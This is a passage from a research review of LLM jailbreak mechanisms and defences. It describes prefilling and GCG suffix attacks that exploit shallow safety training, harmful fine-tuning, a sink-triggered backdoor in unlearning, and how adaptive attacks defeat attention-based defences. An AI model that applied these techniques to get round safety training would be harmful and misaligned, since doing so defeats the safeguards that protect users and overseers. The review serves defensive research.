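Neither the attention formula nor pre-training can explain this difference, which leaves fine-tuning and the way each model formats its prompts as possible explanations. The two models came from different organisations rather than a controlled experiment, so the comparison doesn't identify which part of the fine-tuning mattered. Meta's safety training also had limits, since suffixes made for Llama-2 itself still worked about 40 per cent of the time.

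### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A likely weakness of ordinary safety training is that it acts mainly on how a reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models by measuring how much each pair's predictions differed at each token of the same harmful answers. The difference was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

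The researchers also tested how much the opening words of a refusal could reduce harmful replies on their own. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6 per cent of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 per cent. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. A model trained only to predict text will usually continue a refusal that has already begun, so safety training can appear to succeed by teaching the model little more than how to begin one.

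Qi and colleagues suggest why training would produce this shortcut. People who write example replies for a model don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Later training rewards the model based on replies it generates itself. Once nearly all of those begin with a refusal, the model is hardly ever penalised for what it would say after a harmful beginning.

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose a model gives a compliant opening with probability 0.001 and then continues harmfully with probability 0.9. The probability of a harmful answer is then 0.0009, which looks safe. If an attack raises the probability of the opening to 0.5, the probability of a harmful answer rises to 0.45. If training had also reduced the probability of a harmful continuation to 0.05, the same attack would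 raise the probability of a harmful answer to only 0.025.

This fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that suffixes act mainly through the formatting tokens just before the reply. Attention carries the suffix's influence to those tokens, and the model computes the first word of its reply from them, but shallow safety training may be why so much depends on that word.

To test this explanation, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after starting a harmful answer. They built 256 safety examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model on the refusal alone, and otherwise they put between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness.

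| Test | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Suffixes, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Suffixes, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Reply already started with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply already started with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Altered sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

AdvBench and HEx-PHI are standard sets of harmful requests. On ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent, so it became safer while remaining almost as useful.

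Deeper training almost completely stopped attacks that start the reply for the model from working, but suffixes still worked almost a fifth of the time. Shallow safety training seems to explain much, but not all, of their success. The main comparison is with the original model rather than one trained on the same number of ordinary refusals, so some of the improvement against suffixes could come from the extra safety training rather than its depth. This is a less plausible explanation for the improvement on replies that had already begun harmfully, because ordinary refusals don't teach a model to stop partway.

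Further experiments support the idea that the first tokens matter most. Six training updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent and changed its predictions most at the start of the reply. Full fine-tuning on such examples raised the rate to 88.9 per cent, but to only 4.6 per cent when Qi and colleagues strongly penalised changes to the first five tokens.

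Later work suggests that safety training doesn't have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order and difficulty of the training and measured how strongly the models suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Across three models, average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under a standard method. The paper credits this increase with making the models more resistant to attacks that start their replies for them.

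A model can also continue to detect harm internally while it writes a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the formatting tokens that normally introduce a reply into the middle of harmful answers. The internal vectors at those tokens carried a clear safety signal, much stronger than at the answer's ordinary tokens, and it became easier to read as the answer went on. "Shallow" therefore describes safety training's effect on the model's output better than it describes the model's ability to detect harm.

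### Training on attacks

Adversarial training tests the role of training more directly, because researchers can attack the same model before and after it. For chat models, this means learning to refuse harmful requests that an attack has altered. Finding a successful text for each training example is slow, so newer versions alter the vectors that represent the tokens instead. In this continuous adversarial training, the computer first finds the small disturbance δ that most favours a harmful reply. It then adjusts the model's weights to increase

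log [p(safe reply | e + δ) / p(harmful reply | e + δ)]

where e stands for the token vectors of the harmful request and p for the probability the model gives each reply. Training also includes ordinary instructions so that the model stays useful.

Fu and Wang applied this method to six open chat models, limiting the disturbance to a length of 0.05 per token. Training took less than 17 minutes per model. The table shows how often GCG suffixes succeeded on 100 harmful requests and how often each model's answers to ordinary instructions beat those of an older OpenAI model.

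| Model | Suffix success, before | Suffix success, after | Win rate, before | Win rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% |

The attention formula was the same before and after, so it can't explain these reductions. The gap between the most and least vulnerable models also shrank from 73 to 20 percentage points. The ranking changed too, which a fixed property of the architecture would not produce. Mistral went from second most vulnerable to second least, while Llama-2 became the most vulnerable of the six.

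The loss of usefulness matters because a model's resistance is evidence against an architectural weakness only if the model is still capable. Mistral's win rate fell from 91.0 to 15.8 per cent, so its new resistance is little evidence about capable models. Qwen is a better test because the success rate of suffix attacks on it fell by more than 50 percentage points, while its win rate fell by only 14. But a fifth of the attacks on Qwen still succeeded.

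Fu and Wang also tried a version that discourages the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, from stretching some directions much more than others. Vicuna and Llama-2, which have the same base but had differed greatly in vulnerability, ended up almost equal after this further training. Suffix attacks succeeded 16.4 per cent of the time on Vicuna and 15.6 per cent on Llama-2, and the models' win rates were 65.1 and 65.8 per cent. The models still differed on the attack that has another model rewrite the request, which succeeded 16.0 per cent of the time on Vicuna and 4.6 per cent on Llama-2.

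The training changed only the embedding matrix and the query and key matrices, not the value matrices or feed-forward parts. It could therefore change which tokens receive attention, but it also changed the vectors that every later step uses. Fu and Wang didn't measure how much attention the suffixes received after training, so the results don't show whether the models became safer because the suffixes received less.

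Their theory explains why disturbing vectors could protect against altered text. They study a simplified transformer that estimates a numerical relationship from N examples in its prompt, while an attacker changes the last M of them by up to ρ each. They prove that the model's error under attack is at most a constant plus a term proportional to

(1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

Here the σ values are how much the embedding matrix stretches different directions, σ_min is the smallest, and ε is the size of the disturbance during training. A larger ε lowers this limit. But when ε is 0.05, ε⁴ is about 0.000006, so it makes a noticeable difference only if σ_min is also around 0.05 or less. The simplified transformer also has no softmax, so the proof doesn't cover the dilution that a real suffix causes.

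### Attacks that training misses

Adversarial training can stop elaborate attacks without stopping simple ones. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026), models trained this way may refuse a request with an optimised suffix but answer it when someone puts it in the past tense or translates it.

The researchers blame the training data. Adversarial training searches thoroughly around each example, but it uses a small, fixed set of examples, so it misses many ordinary ways of making a request. To cover more of these, the researchers used a text generator that can take a harmful answer and produce requests that might lead to it. They kept 1,600 of the resulting prompts and used them for continuous adversarial training.

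The paper tests the method on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B and compares it with others, including latent adversarial training, which disturbs vectors deeper inside the network instead of those at its input. It reports that the method made models considerably more robust than earlier methods that rely on fixed datasets did. If so, part of the remaining vulnerability comes from gaps in the training data, as it did for image classifiers trained without pasted patches.

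These failures also weaken the case for attention as the main cause. A request in the past tense contains no text optimised to capture attention. Like any rewording, it could still change the attention pattern, but the simpler explanation is that the model learned to refuse some phrasings and not others. Better training data might not close every gap, though, and a new training method may just leave different ones.

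### Larger models and limited budgets

A July 2026 study of suffixes that target the refusal direction found that smaller models remained vulnerable, while larger ones resisted both these and ordinary suffixes. The researchers, who had limited computing power, considered the result consistent with larger and better safety-trained models being harder to jailbreak.

That explanation combines two causes, and the limited compute budget adds a third. Each step of a suffix search requires running the model, which takes compute roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. A budget that allows 500 steps on a model with 7 billion parameters would allow only about 50 on one with 70 billion. The search on the larger model might also need more steps to succeed.

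Size doesn't predict vulnerability across Fu and Wang's models. Before adversarial training, suffixes worked less often on Gemma-2B than on Vicuna, Mistral or Qwen, which each have about three times as many parameters. But these models come from different developers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. A better test would give several sizes of one model family the same safety training and continue each attack until more computing power stopped raising its success rate.

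### What open models can't settle

Very little of this evidence covers frontier models, the most capable available. The training experiments used models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. Qi and colleagues chose Llama-2 and Gemma because they considered their safety training the closest to what frontier developers used, but they made that judgement in 2024.

The developers of most frontier models keep the weights private, so outside researchers can't measure attention inside these models, optimise suffixes on them, or retrain them and compare the results. They can try suffixes made on open models, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Suffixes made on three other models failed completely on Llama-2, which would have made it look secure, but suffixes made for Llama-2 itself worked on about 40 per cent of requests. A commercial service may also use separate filters,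 so a blocked attack doesn't prove that the model itself would have refused.

Meta released Llama-2's weights but not its full safety-training process, so Qi and colleagues had to add their training on top of Meta's. Fu and Wang also started from finished chat models. These experiments show how far later training can repair a model, but not how vulnerable it would have been with different safety training from the start. A frontier developer could test this by giving copies of one pre-trained model different safety training and then attacking each copy with full access to its weights.

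## Do defences that change attention hold up?

Defences that change attention have sharply reduced the success of attacks in their designers' own tests, mostly with little effect on ordinary use. There is much less evidence that they work against attackers who know about them. When Hu and colleagues reran a suffix attack on models protected by their defence, it succeeded 23 to 34 per cent of the time, depending on the defence's strength, compared with 42 per cent on unprotected models.

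### Weakening the strongest contributions

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that successful suffixes dominate the formatting tokens just before the reply, so they built a defence that shrinks the contributions with the largest attention weights at those tokens. The defence needs no training, and they apply it the same way to every prompt because prompts that contain a suffix aren't labelled in advance.

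The defence lists every contribution that a token in the user's message makes to a formatting token, counting each head in each layer separately. It ranks these contributions by attention weight and multiplies the top 1 per cent by 0.1. In a model with 26 layers of 8 heads, a message of 50 tokens followed by 5 formatting tokens produces 52,000 contributions, and the defence shrinks 520 of them.

The reduction comes after softmax, so the other tokens' weights don't increase to compensate. In the earlier five-token example, the fifth token's weight would in effect fall from 0.82 to 0.08, while the first token's would stay at 0.11. The list also leaves out special tokens, such as the marker that opens the text, so the ordinary attention sink on that marker is unaffected.

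The table shows how often suffix attacks succeeded, how often each model's answers to ordinary instructions beat an older OpenAI model's, and each model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Win rate, before | Win rate, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 65.6% | 63.4% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
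| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 54.3% | 52.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

All three models start at 60 per cent because the researchers selected 1,500 prompts for each model, of which 60 per cent had succeeded, 20 per cent had failed and 20 per cent were borderline. In a separate test, the average suffix optimised for a single request succeeded on only 11 per cent of harmful requests on Gemma and 2 per cent on Llama. The table therefore shows how well the defence stops known jailbreaks, not how often an attacker would succeed.

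Those suffixes also came from attacks on unprotected models. An attacker who could optimise against the protected model might find suffixes that don't depend on a few large weights. The defence also ranks contributions by attention weight alone, which is only a rough guide to their effect. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose this ranking for its simplicity and expect that a better one would improve the results.

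### Sharpening attention

Hu and colleagues' defence, attention sharpening, does almost the opposite. It divides the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by a temperature T below 1 before applying softmax, which widens the gaps between the scores:

new weight of token j = W × e^(s_j/T) / Σ e^(s_k/T)

The sum covers the prompt's tokens, and W is the total weight they had before the change. The prompt therefore receives the same total attention as before, but more of it goes to the tokens that already had higher weights.

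If a request token scores 3 and a suffix token scores 2, ordinary softmax gives the request token a weight of 0.73. Lowering the temperature to 0.4 raises that weight to 0.92, so the defence helps. But if the suffix token scores higher, the defence gives the suffix even more weight. In the five-token example, the fifth token's weight would rise from 0.82 to 0.99, and the first token's would fall from 0.11 to 0.007.

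Hu and colleagues expect the attack to fail whether attention concentrates on the request or on the added text. In the first case, the model should recognise the harm and refuse. In the second, it may lose track of the request and write something irrelevant. A judge that looks for harmful content would count both as successes for the defence, even though in the second case the model hasn't refused or become better at recognising harm.

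The tests used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and prompts from four kinds of jailbreak. They compared the defence with two defences that change the input. Token Highlighter shrinks the vectors of tokens that seem to drive a jailbreak. SmoothLLM runs the model on 20 randomly altered copies of the prompt and combines the replies. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Defence | Attack success | Win rate on ordinary instructions |
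|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% |
| Attention sharpening | 51% | 80.7% |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% |

Attention sharpening did slightly worse on average than Token Highlighter on both measures, although Token Highlighter doesn't edit attention directly. Sharpening has the advantage of adding no computing time or memory, while Token Highlighter needs an extra backward pass through the model to compute gradients. Results also varied widely between models. With sharpening, attacks succeeded 28 per cent of the time on Gemma2-9B but 75 per cent on Mistral-7B.

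The undefended rate is 100 per cent because the researchers kept only prompts that had already succeeded. They generated replies with the models' default settings, which normally involve some randomness, so a few of these prompts would probably have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. Some of the fall to 51 per cent may therefore come from how the prompts were selected.

Sharpening increases the largest attention weights and Ben-Tov and colleagues' defence reduces them, yet both made attacks fail. This could be because optimised suffixes are fragile. The search fits a suffix to one model's exact computation, so any large enough change to that computation may stop the suffix from working. SmoothLLM's random changes to the prompt also defeated most attacks, which supports this explanation. If fragility is the main reason, a defence will lose much of its effect once attackers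 optimise suffixes on the protected model.

### When the attacker can adapt

Hu and colleagues tested this by running GCG directly on the protected models, with suffixes of 60 tokens and 2,000 optimisation steps. On average, the attack succeeded 42 per cent of the time without sharpening, 34 per cent at a temperature of 0.4 and 23 per cent at 0.2. On Qwen2.5-7B, success fell from 63 to 11 per cent at 0.2. On Llama-3.1-8B, where there was little room for improvement, it fell from 11 to 9 per cent.

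The defence therefore did more than break existing suffixes, at least on Qwen. But the lower temperature, which gave the strongest protection, also made answers to ordinary instructions worse. The adaptive test covered only one of the four kinds of jailbreak.

Sharpening can also make the attacker's search harder without making the model safer. GCG uses gradients to choose which tokens to try. Suppose one token's attention score is 2 points higher than another's. With ordinary softmax, a tiny increase in the lower score raises that token's weight by about 0.1 times the increase. At a temperature of 0.2, the factor is only about 0.0002. The gradient through the attention weights is then hundreds of times smaller, although a large enough increase in the lower score would still put that token ahead. Lovisotto and colleagues found that small gradients of this kind misdirected attacks on image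 models.

A search that doesn't use gradients would help show whether sharpened attention makes the model harder to attack or only makes GCG less effective. On Falcon-Mamba, Bosco and Srinivasan found that suffixes optimised without gradients succeeded far more often than those optimised with them. If the same happened with sharpened attention, GCG's low success rate would reflect GCG's limitations more than the defence's strength.

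### Averages that resist outliers

Hou and colleagues designed ProTransformer to limit the effect of unusual value vectors, whatever their attention weights. They start from the fact that attention's output is a weighted average. A weighted average is the point z that minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to the values:

Σ a_j ‖v_j − z‖²

Here a_j is the attention weight of token j and v_j is its value vector. Because the distances are squared, one distant value can shift the result a lot. With equal weights, the average of 1, 1, 1 and 101 is 26. Minimising the plain distances instead of their squares gives the median, which is 1.

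There is no equally simple formula for the median of a set of vectors, so ProTransformer approaches it in steps. It starts with the ordinary attention output and measures how far each value is from it. It then recalculates the average with an extra factor w_j that is smaller for more distant values:

new z = Σ a_j w_j v_j / Σ a_j w_j

If w_j is 1 divided by the distance, the estimate in the example moves from 26 to 11, then 4.6, then 2.2. The paper's default is three steps.

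The version that worked best on BERT ignores distant values altogether:

w_j = max(1/distance − 1/γ, 0)

Any value more than γ away from the current estimate gets a factor of zero. If γ is 50, each 1 is 25 away from the first estimate of 26 and gets a factor of 0.02, while 101 is 75 away and gets zero. The next estimate is therefore exactly 1. But γ has to suit the data. If it were 20, all four numbers would get a factor of zero, and there would be nothing left to average.

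Developers can add this step to a trained model without retraining it. Hou and colleagues tested it on a BERT model that sorted news articles by topic while an attacker replaced words or altered characters. The table shows the percentage of articles the model still classified correctly.

| Version of BERT | No attack | Replaced words (TextFooler) | Altered characters (DeepWordBug) |
|---|---|---|---|
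| Ordinary | 94.2 | 19.7 | 37.5 |
| Robust averaging | 93.2 | 39.2 | 51.8 |
| Adversarial training | 94.1 | 42.1 | 42.4 |
| Both | 94.0 | 56.8 | 61.0 |

Robust averaging did about as well as adversarial training, and the two together did better than either alone. TextFooler queried the protected model an average of 377 times per article and the ordinary one 335 times, which indicates that it searched for new changes on each. However, TextFooler is a standard attack, and nobody had redesigned it to get around robust averaging. Three steps of robust averaging increased BERT's running time from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds.

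The loss of accuracy can be larger on other tasks. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Without protection, it scored 62.5 per cent on ordinary text and 7.9 per cent under attack. One table in the paper gives 63.3 and 28.2 per cent for the protected model, but a more detailed table shows that these two figures come from different settings. The protected model scored 63.3 per cent on ordinary text and 9.4 per cent under attack with γ at 0.2, and 56.0 and 28.2 per cent with γ at 0.4. The setting that gave most of the protection therefore lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 6.5 points compared with the unprotected model.

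The gains on images were larger. The new averaging raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 0.3 to 33.4 per cent under an attack that changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. Accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 98.7 to 98.4 per cent. But the attack took just seven gradient steps. The averaging also changes how gradients pass through the model, so a longer attack, or one that doesn't rely on those gradients, might remove much of the gain.

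### Why a majority of the attention defeats a median

Robust averaging, such as taking a weighted median, works only if the attacker's values are outliers. If the attacker's tokens receive most of the attention, the request's values become the outliers. Suppose three request tokens each have a value of 1 and a weight of 0.1, and an attacker's token has a value of 101 and a weight of 0.7. The weighted average is 71, but the weighted median is 101, so using the median would make the attack worse by discarding what remained of the request.

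Robust averaging is seriously limited against suffixes like those Ben-Tov and colleagues studied, which dominate the formatting tokens. It should help more when an attack relies on a few extreme values with modest attention weights. But it could also suppress useful information, because a head sometimes needs to pick up one unusual value among many similar ones.

Hou and colleagues tested suffixes on Vicuna-7B and found that robust averaging reduced the success rate of those made on the ordinary version of the model to 1.8 per cent. They judged success by checking replies against a list of refusal phrases, so they could have missed harmful replies that contained one. They also ran GCG directly on protected models and note that such attacks can be much stronger than transferred ones. Because the 1.8 per cent figure comes from transferred suffixes, it is not an estimate of how the defence performs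 against an adaptive attacker.

### Training a model to rely on more connections

Other defences change how a model learns to use attention but leave the attention formula unchanged after training. *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention* (Liong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes S-Attend, which randomly blocks attention connections during fine-tuning. Each connection has the same chance of being blocked, set at 10, 20 or 50 per cent. The model can't rely on any single connection, so it has to learn to draw on several sources of information.

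They tested S-Attend with BERT on two multiple-choice reading tests, ReClor and DREAM, and compared it with FreeLB, a form of adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly at the best blocking rate for each test.

| Test and training | Original text | Text altered by TextFooler | Text altered by BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor, ordinary | 51.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
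| ReClor, FreeLB | 50.4 | 50.2 | 49.6 |
| ReClor, S-Attend | 52.8 | 51.4 | 51.2 |
| DREAM, ordinary | 64.7 | 19.3 | 3.8 |
| DREAM, FreeLB | 65.1 | 56.2 | 55.1 |
| DREAM, S-Attend | 64.4 | 54.6 | 53.7 |

On ReClor, the attacks barely affected the model trained with S-Attend, but this apparent protection may depend on how the researchers made the altered texts. The paper refers to attacked test sets but doesn't make clear whether the researchers ran the attacks again on each newly trained model. If they chose the texts to fool the ordinary model, a differently trained model might answer them correctly without being any harder to attack.

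The ordinary model's score of 0.8 per cent is consistent with this. It is far below what guessing would achieve on a multiple-choice test, so the attack had found texts that fooled that particular model. A simple check would be to train BERT again in the ordinary way, with a different random seed, and test it on the same altered texts. If it also scored around 50 per cent, little of the improvement would be due to S-Attend.

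Liong and colleagues also tested the models with HackAttend, which changes attention inside the model rather than the text. It blocks a small share of the connections in one head after another until the model gives a wrong answer. With 1 per cent of connections blocked, it succeeded against the S-Attend model on all the ReClor questions and 97.5 per cent of the DREAM questions that the model had answered correctly. With 0.1 per cent blocked, S-Attend reduced the attack's success rate from 99.6 to 87.1 per cent on ReClor and from 91.2 to 85.1 per cent on DREAM.

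Someone who controls only the text can't directly set chosen attention weights to zero. Changing a word alters keys, values and later queries together, and softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero. HackAttend is presented as a way to understand models, not as a practical attack, so S-Attend's failure against it doesn't show that the defence would fail against altered text. S-Attend does succeed on altered text, but that doesn't show that the model's attention has become robust.

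HackAttend's success is also weaker evidence of a fault in attention than it seems. It can try up to 144 heads on each question and succeeds if any attempt produces a wrong answer. Random choices of layers, heads and connections still changed the answer on 77.9 per cent of ReClor questions and 61.7 per cent of DREAM questions. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, random choices succeeded only 0.6 per cent of the time and targeted ones 27.4 per cent. The attention formula was the same in every case, so the difference must come from the task and from what the model had learned.

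### Surgery and harmful fine-tuning

*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses attention sinks to defend against a different attacker, one who supplies training data. Some companies let customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own examples, and if those include harmful answers, the model can stop refusing harmful requests. *Surgery* proposes a penalty that the company adds during this fine-tuning. It isn't designed to stop a hostile prompt sent to a finished model.

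The method first measures the sink value of each head, which is the average attention that the other tokens give to the sink token. It does this for harmful requests followed by harmful answers, and again for harmful requests followed by refusals. The difference is the head's sink divergence:

d_h = sink value on harmful answers − sink value on refusals

During fine-tuning, the model minimises

ordinary training loss + λ × average over all heads of max(d_h, 0)

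where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one head has a sink value of 0.70 on harmful answers and 0.60 on refusals. Its divergence is 0.10, so the penalty pushes it down. A second head with values of 0.50 and 0.65 has a divergence of −0.15 and adds nothing. The average for these two heads is 0.05. The penalty doesn't remove sinks. It only discourages heads from relying on them more for harmful answers than for refusals.

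Liu and colleagues report that Surgery improved protection by 5.90 per cent on BeaverTails, 11.25 per cent on HarmBench and 9.55 per cent on SorryBench, three standard sets of harmful requests. They compared it with existing methods for safer fine-tuning, including Qi and colleagues' method of limiting changes to the first few words of a reply. With Surgery, the share of harmful replies was on average 9.38 per cent lower than with that method, and the models learned the customers' tasks about equally well. Surgery requires more computation during training, because every step also processes a batch of harmful answers and a batch of refusals.

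The evidence that positive sink divergence causes harmful behaviour is less clear. With one of the existing defences, the number of heads with positive divergence rose by only 5 per cent, from 553 to 580, as the share of harmful training data rose from zero to a half, and this is a correlation. Liu and colleagues also disabled heads of each kind, but their paper contradicts itself about the result. A heading and a figure caption say that disabling heads with positive divergence made the model less harmful, while the text under the heading says the opposite. Surgery could work even if the explanation were wrong, because a penalty can help by keeping the model close to its original behaviour.

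Attackers can also use sinks during training. Shang and colleagues (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues, found that an attacker can plant a backdoor in unlearning, the removal of unwanted knowledge from a model. The knowledge then seems to be gone but returns when a hidden trigger appears at a sink position.

### Which defences faced an adaptive attack

The table compares the tests of the five defences. For Surgery, an adaptive attacker would be a customer who knew about the penalty and chose training data to get around it.

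| Defence | What the attacker controls | Adaptive testing |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening the strongest contributions (Ben-Tov and colleagues) | Prompt | None; all the suffixes came from unprotected models |
| Attention sharpening (Hu and colleagues) | Prompt | GCG only; average success fell from 42% to 34% or 23% |
| Robust averaging (Hou and colleagues) | Input text or image | Standard attacks run directly on protected models |
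| S-Attend (Liong and colleagues) | Input text | Unclear whether the attacks ran again after training |
| Surgery (Liu and colleagues) | Fine-tuning data | Not comparable with attacks on prompts |

Even the tests in the second and third rows used existing attacks. Running a standard attack on a protected model is a minimum test. A fully adaptive attacker would study the defence and change the attack's goal or search method to suit it.

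The history of defences for image models shows why it matters to test a defence against attacks designed specifically for it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine newly accepted defences and found that seven depended on making gradients uninformative. It overcame six of those completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) got past 13 more, although their designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

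Defences for language models have fared no better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The original papers for most of the 12 had reported attack success rates close to zero.

### Other things a defence has to show

A low success rate per attempt can still give an attacker a good chance overall, because attackers can usually try more than once. On the Gemma model protected by Ben-Tov and colleagues' defence, 9.3 per cent of the test prompts still worked. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 62 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are harder to jailbreak than others, so the true figure could be quite different.

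A defence also has to leave the model useful, but a general test of usefulness can miss over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both used a standard set of 805 ordinary instructions, and a model could do well on these and still refuse to explain how to store bleach safely. Over-refusal matters because harmful requests may be rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a defence wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the harmless ones, it refuses about 20 harmless requests for every harmful request it could stop.

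The choice of judge can also favour some defences over others. If a defence makes the model incoherent, a judge that checks for refusal phrases understates how well the defence works, while a judge that checks for harmful content does not detect the incoherence. Using both judges, and having people check a sample of the replies, would show whether the model is refusing or has stopped making sense. Ben-Tov and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Hou and colleagues each used a single judge for their jailbreak results.

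Finally, a defence should outperform simpler alternatives. Bosco and Srinivasan's defence uses the refusal direction to change the model's internal vectors when a prompt looks harmful. It only matched a detector that answered such prompts with a fixed refusal, so changing the vectors added no measurable benefit.

Another obvious comparison for suffix attacks is a filter that rejects improbable text. Optimised suffixes are usually unreadable, so a filter can often detect them by how poorly a language model predicts their tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared their protected models only with unprotected ones. A filter could reject unusual but harmless text, such as computer code, so their defence may still have an advantage, though this would need testing.

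### What a lasting repair would mean

If a defence kept a capable softmax transformer safe from strong adaptive attacks for years, that would be strong evidence, though not proof, that the attention formula does not make jailbreaks inevitable.

S-Attend and Surgery change how a model is trained but not the attention formula. If either kept a capable model safe from the attack it addresses, the weakness would have to come from training, because the same formula would work safely with different weights. For Surgery, this would apply only to the loss of refusals during fine-tuning, not to suffix attacks.

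Robust averaging and Ben-Tov and colleagues' defence change how a transformer computes attention. If either held up, ordinary attention could still be at fault, because the defence might work by replacing the part that causes the weakness. Researchers would then need to test whether different training could protect an ordinary transformer equally well.

Attention sharpening is closer to a change in the weights than a change to the attention formula. When all the tokens in view belong to the prompt, dividing every score by T has the same effect as multiplying the query matrix by 1/T, and training could in principle produce those larger queries. If sharpening keeps working as a defence, that would therefore suggest that ordinary softmax attention can be made safer without replacing it.

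The failure of one defence doesn't show that every other repair must fail. Sharpening attention, for example, may fail because it strengthens the wrong token, and robust averaging may fail because the attacker's tokens receive most of the attention. Repeated failures of very different defences make an easy repair less likely, but they don't show that attention is the cause, since a general weakness of language models would produce the same failures.

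A defence that cuts an attack's success rate from 42 to 23 per cent may be worth using if it takes few resources, because it makes attackers work harder. But it doesn't refute the claim that some attack works on every capable transformer, because the attack still succeeds on almost a quarter of requests.
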